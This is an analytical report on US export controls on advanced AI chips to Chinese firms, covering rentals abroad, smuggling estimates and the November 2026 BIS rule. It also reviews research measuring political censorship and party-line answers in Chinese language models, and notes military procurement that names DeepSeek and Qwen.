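The copying is easy. A model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters at one byte each, downloads in under four hours at one gigabit per second. Training data can be bulkier, especially if it includes video. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. At eight chips per server, those servers would hold slightly more chips than DeepSeek used for V3.

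Renting was lawful because American export law covered the movement of goods, software and technical information, and a rented chip stays where it is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took this view of cloud computing in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But the government may now dispute the legality of some earlier rentals. The November rule contains "contestable assertions" about them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

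The rules on buying chips for use abroad were stricter than those on renting them. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer is. Some exporters came to doubt this because the Biden administration folded the requirement into its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, in January 2025, and the Trump administration said four months later that it would not enforce that scheme. On 31 May 2026 BIS said in guidance that the older requirement still applied. A supplier therefore needed a licence to sell a Blackwell chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, but the subsidiary could rent one from a local company without a licence. The guidance also let data centre operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

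### ByteDance's chips in Malaysia

ByteDance is the best-documented large user of foreign chips. It has more reason than most Chinese firms to put computers abroad, because TikTok earns money from hundreds of millions of users outside China. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned to spend $6.8 billion that year on training capacity overseas, more than the 40 billion yuan ($5.5 billion) it had set aside for chips in China. ByteDance called the information incorrect. Later that year the newspaper reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were training their latest models in South-East Asia.

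The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud on a plan to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. A B200 is 2.3 times as fast as an H200 in 8-bit arithmetic, so the installation would equal about 82,000 H200s. That is eight times the batch of H200s that Beijing reportedly let ByteDance bring into China in August, and about as much as Nvidia's licensed sales of Hopper chips to China in the three months to October. At 35% of their rated 16-bit speed, the B200s could finish a training run the size of V4-Pro's in about four days.

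This was a plan, and it is unclear how many of the chips were running by November. Some may serve TikTok's foreign users instead of training models. Even so, one rental deal could have given ByteDance more training capacity than it could get through Beijing's permits, using chips that no firm may legally import into China.

Several other companies have reportedly used the same route. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* describes how Megaspeed International built data centres across South-East Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies. The White House has accused Moonshot of using Blackwell servers in Thailand.

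### How many chips were smuggled?

The largest published estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, measured by the electricity they use. That would power about 1.1 million Hopper chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, including each chip's share of the server and cooling, or 750,000 Blackwells at 2 kilowatts each. The Blackwells would have the computing power of about 1.7 million H200s. Either amount is more computing power than Epoch AI expects from all the chips Huawei makes in 2026.

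The public part of the argument rests on trade statistics and has three steps:

1. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore shows up only in China's figures.
2. Many of these servers are too expensive to be ordinary ones. Dividing value by units gives an average of $350,000 to $450,000 for those arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia, which is about what a server with eight advanced AI chips costs.
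3. The average price jumped in 2026.

The first step shows that a lot of goods take an indirect route, but it gives little evidence of what they are. The customs category includes general-purpose servers, which anyone may sell to China. The ratio of 75 is high partly because Taiwan ships so little directly. Some of the gap may be licensed H200s, which travel from Taiwan to the United States for testing before they go to China.

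The price evidence is better. Licensed H200s would not normally pass through Malaysia, and few ordinary servers cost $400,000. But some expensive servers are legal, including those with permitted Nvidia chips or very large amounts of memory, which has been scarce. An average price can also come from a mix of cheap and extremely expensive machines. Nanos and colleagues go much too far in calling the public statistics "infallible".

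The statistics also account for only part of the estimated total. SemiAnalysis puts the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server, that would buy about 220,000 chips, which would use roughly 0.4 gigawatts. The rest must come from earlier years, other routes or the firm's private data. SemiAnalysis believes the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States.

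Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling, though less than 1.5 gigawatts. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including one of its founders. They alleged that the three had sold $2.5 billion of servers to a South-East Asian company that passed many of them on to China, and had used dummy servers to fool inspectors.

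The table converts these figures into electricity, assuming $300,000 for a server with eight Hopper chips.

| Evidence | Amount | Period | Approximate power (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, total | not given in chips | not given | more than 1.5 |
| SemiAnalysis, suspicious trade | $11 billion or more | 2026 | 0.4 |
| Center for a New American Security, median | 140,000 chips | 2024 | 0.2 |
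| Supermicro charges | $2.5 billion, not all of it diverted | 2024–2025 | up to 0.1 |
| Hao Global guilty pleas | $160 million | 2024–2025 | less than 0.01 |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some chips twice. Court cases also cover only smugglers investigators caught. A total of several hundred megawatts seems well supported. A total of 1.5 gigawatts is possible, but that estimate depends on data that SemiAnalysis sells and outsiders cannot easily check.

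In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the problem, saying there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The company is now more cautious. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. That may be a response to the new licence rule, so it isn't necessarily an admission that earlier shipments were diverted. Huang, who resigned in November and has since returned, testified to the Senate about these issues on 3 December.

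### What the November rule requires

BIS announced the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which led to his resignation. Unusually, BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. TechSpot reports that Chris McGuire told The Wall Street Journal this showed that the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, had resisted the rule "to the bitter end".

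According to the two law firms, the rule requires a company to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement still attaches to the chips, but it now depends on who will use them as well as where they go. It applies worldwide and also covers firms from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. Some summaries, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), say more broadly that the rule treats remote access as an export.

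"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. An H200's is about 15,800, so the threshold is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H200s}$$

or about 330 B200s. A cluster just under this limit would need about five months to repeat V3's main training run and 14 months for V4-Pro's, assuming 35% of rated 16-bit speed. ByteDance's planned installation in Malaysia is more than 100 times the limit.

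The rule counts "linked data centers" together to stop firms from avoiding the threshold by renting, for example, 700 H200s in each of ten places. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Ten sites sharing a training run would probably count as linked. Inference, or answering users' questions, is easier to divide because each site can run its own copy of the finished model. The threshold is therefore likely to restrict training more than inference.

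It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them combined. Wiley's alert refers to computing power provided to "an entity", which could mean that each company has its own allowance. Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" and suggests that operators consider separating Chinese customers' computing from other customers', which implies that all the Chinese customers count together. If each company has its own allowance, a large data centre could still rent to dozens of small Chinese start-ups.

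The other main provisions, according to Morrison Foerster, are:

- Five more countries. Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies with an American headquarters or parent can qualify for an exemption if the exporter reports the transaction.
- Existing rentals. A data centre that was already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise it must stop or "face future export restrictions".
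- Changes of use. An operator cannot avoid the rule by buying chips for a local customer and later renting them to a Chinese one.
- Chip manufacturing. Chinese chip designers will find it harder to have their designs made by foreign manufacturers such as TSMC.

The penalty for existing rentals should work well on operators that want to buy more Nvidia chips, but less well on one that already has all it needs. The rule also has an exception for commercial recommenders, the systems that choose which videos or products to show people. That could matter a lot to ByteDance, because TikTok depends on one. If the exception lets ByteDance keep large clusters abroad, regulators would have to find out whether it was using the chips to recommend videos or to train a language model.

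Data centres inside the United States are another gap. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build one there and use it from abroad. An export licence would not obviously cover the chips in it, because they never leave the country.

### First effects and forecasts

Within weeks, Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers in South-East Asia that they could not ship servers already on order. Some data centre operators with Chinese customers are reportedly looking for buyers for their Nvidia hardware, and lenders have frozen related financing, according to Nanos and colleagues. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At an assumed $4 an hour per Blackwell chip, that would have rented about 72,000 chips for five years, twice as many as in ByteDance's Malaysian plan. Some of the delayed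 business may still go ahead once operators have licences.

Nobody can yet have observed an effect on Chinese models, because existing rentals may continue until February and laboratories take months to turn computing power into a new model. Experts told AFP that the restrictions could slow Chinese laboratories in the short term and give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips (Deccan Chronicle, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs*, 2026). SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may move training to China and run inference overseas.

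The second forecast would reverse what ByteDance and Alibaba reportedly did in 2025. It is consistent with the rule's threshold, since small, separate inference sites could stay under it. But training in China requires good chips there, and Huawei's Ascends have so far done much better at inference than at training. Losing foreign training capacity would probably hurt ByteDance most. It might hurt DeepSeek less, since nothing public suggests that DeepSeek depended on rented chips abroad, and the disputed claim about V4 concerns Blackwells inside China.

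Firms that relied on rentals seem likely to progress more slowly, as forecast, but it is hard to guess by how much. Beijing could offset much of the loss by releasing the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, which together have about seven times the computing power of ByteDance's planned B200s.

### Beijing's reach over chips abroad

Rented chips best support the argument that foreign computing power makes a firm less dependent on the state. ByteDance needed Beijing's approval for its 10,000 H200s, but it needed no such purchase permit to rent chips in Malaysia. If the American rule closes that route, ByteDance will have to rely more on licensed H200s, which Beijing rations, and on Chinese chips, which Beijing wants it to buy. The rule may therefore make the firm's models worse and its choice of chips more in line with state plans.

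The usual reply is that a Chinese firm remains under Chinese law wherever its chips are. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Police in Beijing cannot seize a server in Malaysia, but they can summon the managers who control it, and the firm usually brings the finished model back to China. A chatbot for the Chinese public also needs official approval, wherever the developer trained it.

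This reply is convincing about political answers and official demands for data or access to a model, because renting abroad would not free ByteDance from either. It is weaker on industrial compliance, because officials cannot use a purchase permit as leverage over a firm that doesn't need one. They could still restrict foreign rentals, since Chinese law already lets them review transfers of important data abroad. Beijing seems to have tolerated the rentals, perhaps because they gave Chinese firms better models without putting large numbers of American chips on the mainland.

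Smuggled chips also come without a permit, but they sit inside China, where officials can find them. A firm that broke Chinese import rules to get them has given officials a reason to punish it whenever they choose, so smuggled chips could leave it more exposed to the state than rented ones would. Smugglers also don't do the customer screening required of licensed exporters, so a military institute can buy from them as easily as a start-up can. If the November rule pushes some firms from renting chips to smuggling them, Washington will lose the option of cutting off those firms' computing by pressuring the operator, and only Beijing will be able to reach the chips they use.

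## Tests of political answers in Chinese models

Chinese rules on what a chatbot may tell the Chinese public are the same for every developer, regardless of who owns it or where its chips are. Extra chips therefore seem less likely to change a model's political answers than other parts of its state alignment, and the published tests mostly fit that expectation.

### What the law requires

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu (2026) describe the main duties in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 requires a provider to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC),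 the internet regulator, before launching a service that could influence public opinion. In 2024, 238 services completed this filing.

A technical standard from February 2024, TC260-003, turned these duties into tests that a developer runs before it files:

- Training data: the developer must reject any source if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful.
- Keywords: the developer needs a list of at least 10,000 for filtering.
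- General questions: it needs a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.
- Questions to refuse: it needs at least 500, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled.
- Questions to answer: it needs at least 500, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those sampled.

A national standard, GB/T 45654, replaced this one in November 2025 and kept the same approach.

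Under the last requirement, a chatbot that refused to discuss anything about China would fail, because the questions it must answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes. Developers therefore have a reason to teach approved answers as well as refusals, and a study that counts only refusals will miss part of the effect.

Neither the Measures nor the standard treats state-owned and private developers differently. In a report on its enforcement campaign of April to July 2025, the CAC named the start-up Baichuan, which had stopped using questionable data sources, and the security company 360, which had improved its filters. The CAC may still be stricter with some firms than others, but the written rules can't explain differences between firms.

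The Measures cover only developers that offer a service to the public in China, and publishing a model's parameters is not in itself such a service. A firm could in principle publish a less censored model than the one in its app.

### The CCP alignment score

CAISI, the US government's model evaluator, has produced the most useful single measure of political answers. Its "CCP alignment score" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party) works roughly as follows:

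1. CAISI puts questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations to a model in several languages. The first dataset had 190 questions, and CAISI later expanded it.
2. Each question has "narrative flags", the party's talking points on that subject.
3. CAISI runs the model on its own servers, so filters in the developer's app cannot affect the answers.
4. For each answer, it works out the percentage of the talking points that the model aligns with, and then averages these percentages.

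If question $i$ has $t_i$ talking points and the answer aligns with $a_i$ of them, the score over $n$ questions is

$$\text{score} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{a_i}{t_i}$$

A model would score 25% if it repeated every talking point on a quarter of the questions, or one in four on every question, so a score of 26% does not mean that 26% of the answers were propaganda. On this definition, a model that refused every question would seem to score zero, despite being heavily censored.

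The table shows scores from both of CAISI's datasets. The V3.1 and American figures come from TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

| Dataset | Model | Release | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 9.3% | 0.9% |
| First | DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 25.7% | 15.9% |
| First | DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 12% | 5% |
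| First | American models, including GPT-5 | various | 2–3% | 2–3% |
| Second | DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | about 26% | not given |
| Second | Alibaba Qwen3-Next-80B | September 2025 | about 14% | not given |
| Second | Moonshot Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | about 26% | 7% |

CAISI warns that scores from the two datasets are not directly comparable because the second has more questions and more flags. R1-0528 scores about 26% in Chinese on both, but comparisons across the datasets, such as V3.1's 12% with Qwen's 14%, are still unreliable.

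Kimi K2 Thinking's censorship score depends heavily on the language. In Chinese, it matches R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but it is fairly open in English and more so in Spanish and Arabic. This may be because Moonshot trained it mainly to satisfy the Chinese regulator and paid less attention to other languages.

The three DeepSeek scores from the first dataset are especially informative because the models share a base. DeepSeek built both R1 and R1-0528 on the original V3 base model, and it made V3.1 by training that base on about 6% more tokens. Yet the score in Chinese almost tripled from R1 to R1-0528 within four months, then fell by half with V3.1 within another three. The company had no state shareholders in this period, and the compute in the main training run barely changed. DeepSeek used more compute for R1-0528's post-training than for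 R1's, but the later V3.1 scored lower. Post-training choices seem to best explain the swings.

China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports that the first version of R1 often tried to answer sensitive questions in as much depth as ChatGPT would, while R1-0528 tended to reply with official slogans.

V3.1's lower score also counts against the popular claim, made in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, that CAISI found political alignment "deepening with every new Chinese model" in Mandarin, English and other languages. Alignment deepened from R1 to R1-0528 but not from R1-0528 to V3.1, and Kimi K2 Thinking's answers in Spanish and Arabic don't fit the claim either. In its own summary, CAISI makes the safer claim that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading party narratives as the American ones, although results varied widely around that average.

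### Refusals and false answers

Pan and Xu compared more developers than CAISI did, though most of the models they tested are old. They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each 100 times. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually.

| Model | Year tested | Refusals in Chinese |
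|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | about 36% |
| Baidu's Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| Zhipu's ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0–2.8% |

The accuracy results are less clear-cut. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22% of the time, but Baichuan's and ChatGLM's were wrong only about 8% of the time, within the American models' range of 6–10%. In one wrong answer, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

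Pan and Xu tested two explanations for the refusals other than regulation. The first was that Chinese training data was mainly responsible. Refusals fell when the questions were asked in English, but by much less than the gap between Chinese and American models, which suggests that training data was not the main cause. The second was that Chinese models were worse or more cautious in general, but the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. Pan and Xu say that this does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. Combined with the existence of rules that explicitly demand refusals, however, these results make regulation by far the most likely cause.

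### What DeepSeek leaves out

Reasoning models show their working, so researchers can look for material that a model considered and then left out of its answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara did this with DeepSeek-R1 in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025). They took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed and asked the model, in Mandarin, to comment on each. They also asked about 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2021 Suez Canal blockage.

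DeepSeek's service returned an error or a blank answer for 12 of the sensitive topics, or 1.9%. For another 72, or 11.1%, the model's reasoning included key words from the topic but its final answer included none of them. These omissions were most common for questions about courts and police, politics and history. The researchers found none for technology or the environment.

The researchers then gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and asked it to write an answer, to see what R1 might have said. On questions about specific events, R1's own answers left out words such as "transparency", "facts" and "policy" more often than V3's did. On broader themes, R1 more often used "innovation" and "enhance", which are both common in the party newspaper People's Daily.

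The word comparison is suggestive but rough. It would count a good answer that used synonyms as an omission, and V3's answers may already have been censored, since V3 is also a DeepSeek model. The comparison group also had only 20 harmless topics. Even if harmless topics had the same 11.1% omission rate, a sample of 20 would have no omissions about one time in ten.

Qiu and colleagues found problems with 13% of topics in total, while Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek refused 36% of questions. These results do not conflict, because Pan and Xu asked about many dissidents and protests and counted polite refusals, whereas Qiu and colleagues' 1.9% covers only errors and blanks. A percentage for "censorship" means little without the questions and the definition used.

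### The Taiwan benchmark

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models with ten questions about Taiwan, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", in Traditional Chinese and in English. To pass, an answer had to avoid Beijing's standard phrases, address the question directly, and acknowledge the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name.

| Model | Passed in Chinese (of 10) | Passed in English (of 10) |
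|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 (France) | 4 | 3 |
| Ten American models, average | 8.1 | 8.8 |

The gap between Chinese and American models is too large to dismiss. But Ko is a Taiwanese legislator, and the test measures agreement with Taipei's position as well as freedom from Beijing's. An answer that called Taiwan's status disputed and took no side would fail. This probably helps explain why a French model did so badly, and why xAI's Grok 3 passed 11 of the 20 questions, the same number as MiniMax M2.

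Ko also overstates the differences between languages. Ko says that 15 of the 17 models show a language bias, but five models had identical outcomes in both languages in the paper's own results, which leaves 12. Ko suggests that Chinese developers deliberately trained their models to promote Beijing's views to English speakers, because three of the models did worse in English. Two of those three differed by a single question. DeepSeek Chat differed by four, which Ko reports as statistically significant (p = 0.046), but the method used is unreliable for such small numbers, and an exact test gives p = 0.125. CAISI, which used far more questions, found the opposite pattern, with more party talking points in Chinese than in English.

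*Controlling information in the age of AI* reports a third test, in which DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen gave nearly the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin, across about 30 topics and more than 100 prompts. One possible reason this differs from CAISI's result is that a company can apply the same filters to every language in its chatbot, while CAISI tested models without those filters.

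### Data, training or filter?

Censorship can enter a model at three points, and the differences matter to anyone who downloads one.

Training data is the earliest influence on a model's political answers. Chinese censors have removed much material from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on it will learn less about protests and more about official positions. This affects American models too. GPT-4o and two of the Claude models each passed two fewer of Ko's questions in Chinese than in English, though presumably neither OpenAI nor Anthropic intended to favor Beijing. The effect looks real but small compared with the gap between American and Chinese models.

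The second point is post-training, when a developer rewards some answers and discourages others. According to ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, developers must fine-tune their models toward official values to pass registration with the CAC. The CAISI scores are the best evidence that this changes the model itself, because CAISI ran the models without any Chinese company's filters. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* describes a China Media Project test in which Qwen3 wrote out rules for itself. Its rules for questions about China included "Keep the answer positive and constructive", but for questions about the United States, Kenya and Belgium the rule was to be neutral and objective. This is weaker evidence than the scores, because a model can invent such rules when asked for them.

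Finally, the hosted service can filter conversations. ChinaTalk describes keyword filters that make users restart the conversation after a sensitive word. Similar filters probably produced the message "Content Exists Risk", which DeepSeek's service returned for four of Qiu and colleagues' topics, and the errors that Qwen3 Max's service returned for some of Ko's questions.

A downloaded model runs without the filter, but its data and training still affect its answers. Developers can remove those effects, at least in part. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 censored topics, and it reported that the new version answered them openly. Other developers have used "abliteration", which finds and suppresses the pattern inside a model that leads to refusals.

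A model that no longer refuses may still give slanted answers. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some that foreign developers had built on Chinese ones, and found none completely free of what the party calls "guidance" of public opinion. They say the slant remained in versions of DeepSeek whose developers had removed the refusals. The study was qualitative and received funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, and "completely free" is a strict standard. But the distinction between refusing and slanting is useful, and it is consistent with a Chinese standard that requires models to answer some political questions.

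### Distilled models may lose the censorship

In July 2026 the San Francisco company CTGT reported that a model it had distilled from DeepSeek's V4-Flash did not reproduce the original's censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how CTGT gave both models 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention China. AI models from four American companies judged the answers. DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence that detention camps for Uyghurs existed, while the distilled model said the evidence showed that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

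CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship disappeared. The likely reason seems to be that the training data contained few political answers to copy, since CTGT built its model with financial work in mind. The new model would then have answered political questions as it did before distillation. Distilling thousands of V4-Flash's answers about Xinjiang might have produced a very different result.

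An earlier paper, *R1dacted* (Naseh et al., 2025), found that R1's censorship did carry over to models distilled from it. But DeepSeek had made several of those models by training Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's outputs, so some of the censorship may have come from Qwen.

In fine-tuning, unlike distillation, the developer starts with the Chinese model's parameters. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* cites a chatbot for Ugandan languages, fine-tuned from Qwen3, that still repeated Beijing's preferred narratives about China and also softened criticism of Uganda's government. A company that adapts a Chinese model will probably keep some of its political slant unless it trains the model to remove it. Distilling the model's outputs may avoid the slant, particularly if those outputs are not about politics.

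### Do closer state ties mean more obedient answers?

The published tests show no clear relationship between a developer's state ties and its models' political answers. On CAISI's second dataset, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same in Chinese. DeepSeek had no state shareholders when it released R1-0528, while government bodies indirectly hold about 18% of Moonshot. Alibaba does more business with public bodies than either company, and its Qwen3-Next-80B scored lower than both models. Zhipu has public shareholders and is on the US Entity List for alleged military work. Its refusal rate was the lowest of the four Chinese developers in Pan and Xu's study.

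This isn't good evidence that state ties don't matter, because the models differ in other ways. Zhipu released the tested version of ChatGLM before the Interim Measures took effect, so its low rate may reflect the release date more than the company. Pan and Xu add that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain the rate. Neither CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's V4-Pro nor its assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 gives a CCP alignment score, so they don't provide a newer comparison.

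There are also too few developers to test whether closer state ties go with more official answers. The four main ones are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank their state ties, the ranking of their answers would match perfectly by chance one time in 24, because four firms can be ordered in 24 ways. Adding more models from the same firms doesn't help much, because models from one firm differ so widely. For example, DeepSeek Chat passed six of Ko's 20 questions and DeepSeek R1 passed none.

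Chinese law makes the comparison even harder because it sets a minimum level of censorship for every public chatbot. An outsider can therefore observe only what firms do beyond that minimum. No large Chinese developer is exempt from the law, so there is no comparison group.

A firm's target market may affect its models' political answers more than its shareholders do. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and measured how favourable each description was. They found that the Chinese models' descriptions differed according to whether the models were aimed at users abroad or at home. A company that wants foreign customers has a commercial reason to avoid sounding like Chinese state media, at least in English.

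Comparing DeepSeek's models from before and after the state bought shares is now a better test of how state ownership affects political answers than any comparison between firms. DeepSeek released the V4 preview in April 2026, before it had state shareholders, and V4.1-Flash in September, after China's national AI fund had bought in. Anyone can download both models and ask them the same questions. A difference in their answers could still have other causes, such as new training data, but no difference would suggest that the fund's votes had not yet affected political answers.

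### Does more compute mean more obedient answers?

Three of CAISI's scores seem at first to suggest that models trained with more compute score higher. R1-0528 and Kimi K2 Thinking have almost twice the score of Qwen3-Next-80B, and the main training runs behind them took roughly ten times the compute. By the usual rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per active parameter per training token, those runs took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-Next-80B, with 3 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took about 2.7 × 10²³.

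The original R1 and R1-0528 came from the same main run, but the original scored barely a third as high on the first dataset, so main-run compute can't explain the difference. A bigger model might also mention more talking points because it writes longer answers, without being any more loyal.

Teaching political answers is also extremely cheap. If each of Perplexity's 40,000 prompts and its answer came to 2,000 tokens, the whole set would be 80 million tokens. One pass through it with a model of R1's size would take

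$$6 \times 37 \text{ billion} \times 80 \text{ million} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP}$$

or about 14 hours on a single H800 at the speed of the V3 run. (No single H800 could hold the model, so in practice a cluster would finish in minutes.) Perplexity used its data to remove censorship, but adding censorship with a dataset of the same size would cost about the same. Writing the answers, checking them and repeating the process would cost more, perhaps a hundred times more, and that would still be well under 0.1% of V3's training compute.

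### What extra chips would probably change

Supplying more chips would most likely make the models more capable and help them reach more people, while leaving their censorship about the same. This is an inference, because nobody seems to have compared the political answers of a developer's models before and after its chip supply changed.

Chip supply could still have a large effect on how many official answers users receive. That number depends on how many people use a model, how often they ask about sensitive subjects and how often the model gives the official line. Chips mainly affect the number of users, by making a model more attractive and letting its developer serve more people. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. According to Colville and colleagues, 39% of the fine-tuned models that appeared on Hugging Face in the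 first half of 2025 were based on Qwen models.

A more capable model doesn't always attract more users, though. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out, but a month later its downloads were only 10% of R1's at the same age. Most people also ask chatbots about work, homework and code, where political training rarely matters. But it can affect answers to questions that don't seem political. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

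The inference is most likely to be wrong in assuming that censorship would stay about the same. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) argues that Beijing relaxes its control of technology when it feels behind and tightens ideological control when it feels strong. If so, chips that helped Chinese models catch up could lead officials to demand stricter answers. R1-0528's high score, four months after R1 made DeepSeek famous, fits this account, but V3.1's much lower score three months later does not. Any such tightening would probably come through the CAC's rules, so it would also affect firms that had received no extra chips.

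## Military and police use of Chinese models

Units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) buy much of what they need through public notices. Since at least October 2024, some of these notices have named commercial language models. They are the best public evidence of military interest in the models, but they don't prove that a unit bought or used one.

### What military units have asked for

*Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (Datenna, 2025) and *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) searched the notices for military AI in general. Datenna sells data on China, and Probasco and colleagues work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) and a Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2025) looked for DeepSeek by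 name. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) looked for both models and chips.

| Source | Period | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datenna | 2020 to August 2025 | tenders with words for "smart" or "intelligence", among more than 850,000 records | 1,617 |
| Probasco and colleagues | January 2023 to December 2024 | requests related to command, surveillance and targeting | thousands |
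| Cheung and Lau | six months to October 2025 | documents calling for tools based on DeepSeek | dozens |
| Reuters | 2025, up to October | tenders naming DeepSeek / naming Qwen | a dozen / one |
| McFaul and Bresnick | 2023 to 2026 | requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware | hundreds |

Only the counts by Reuters and by Cheung and Lau are for named models. Probasco and colleagues studied thousands of requests, but their study period ended five days after DeepSeek released V3, so the requests provide almost no evidence about DeepSeek. According to BusinessWorld, Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Cheung and Lau had seen, so a dozen is the firmer figure for 2025.

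The share of military buying this represents is hard to determine. Cheung and Lau say the PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. At that rate, Datenna's 850,000 records would cover 34 days rather than the five years they span, so the two figures must count different things. By either figure, language models are a tiny part of the total.

The tasks are more informative than the counts:

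- Analysis. In August 2025 a unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system to translate, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. DeepSeek's main models handled only text at the time, so the system would have needed another model for the images.
- Command. McFaul and Bresnick found a request for a DeepSeek-based system to control a group of unmanned vehicles. In January 2026 the military sought servers for a command system that would support both Qwen and DeepSeek, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).
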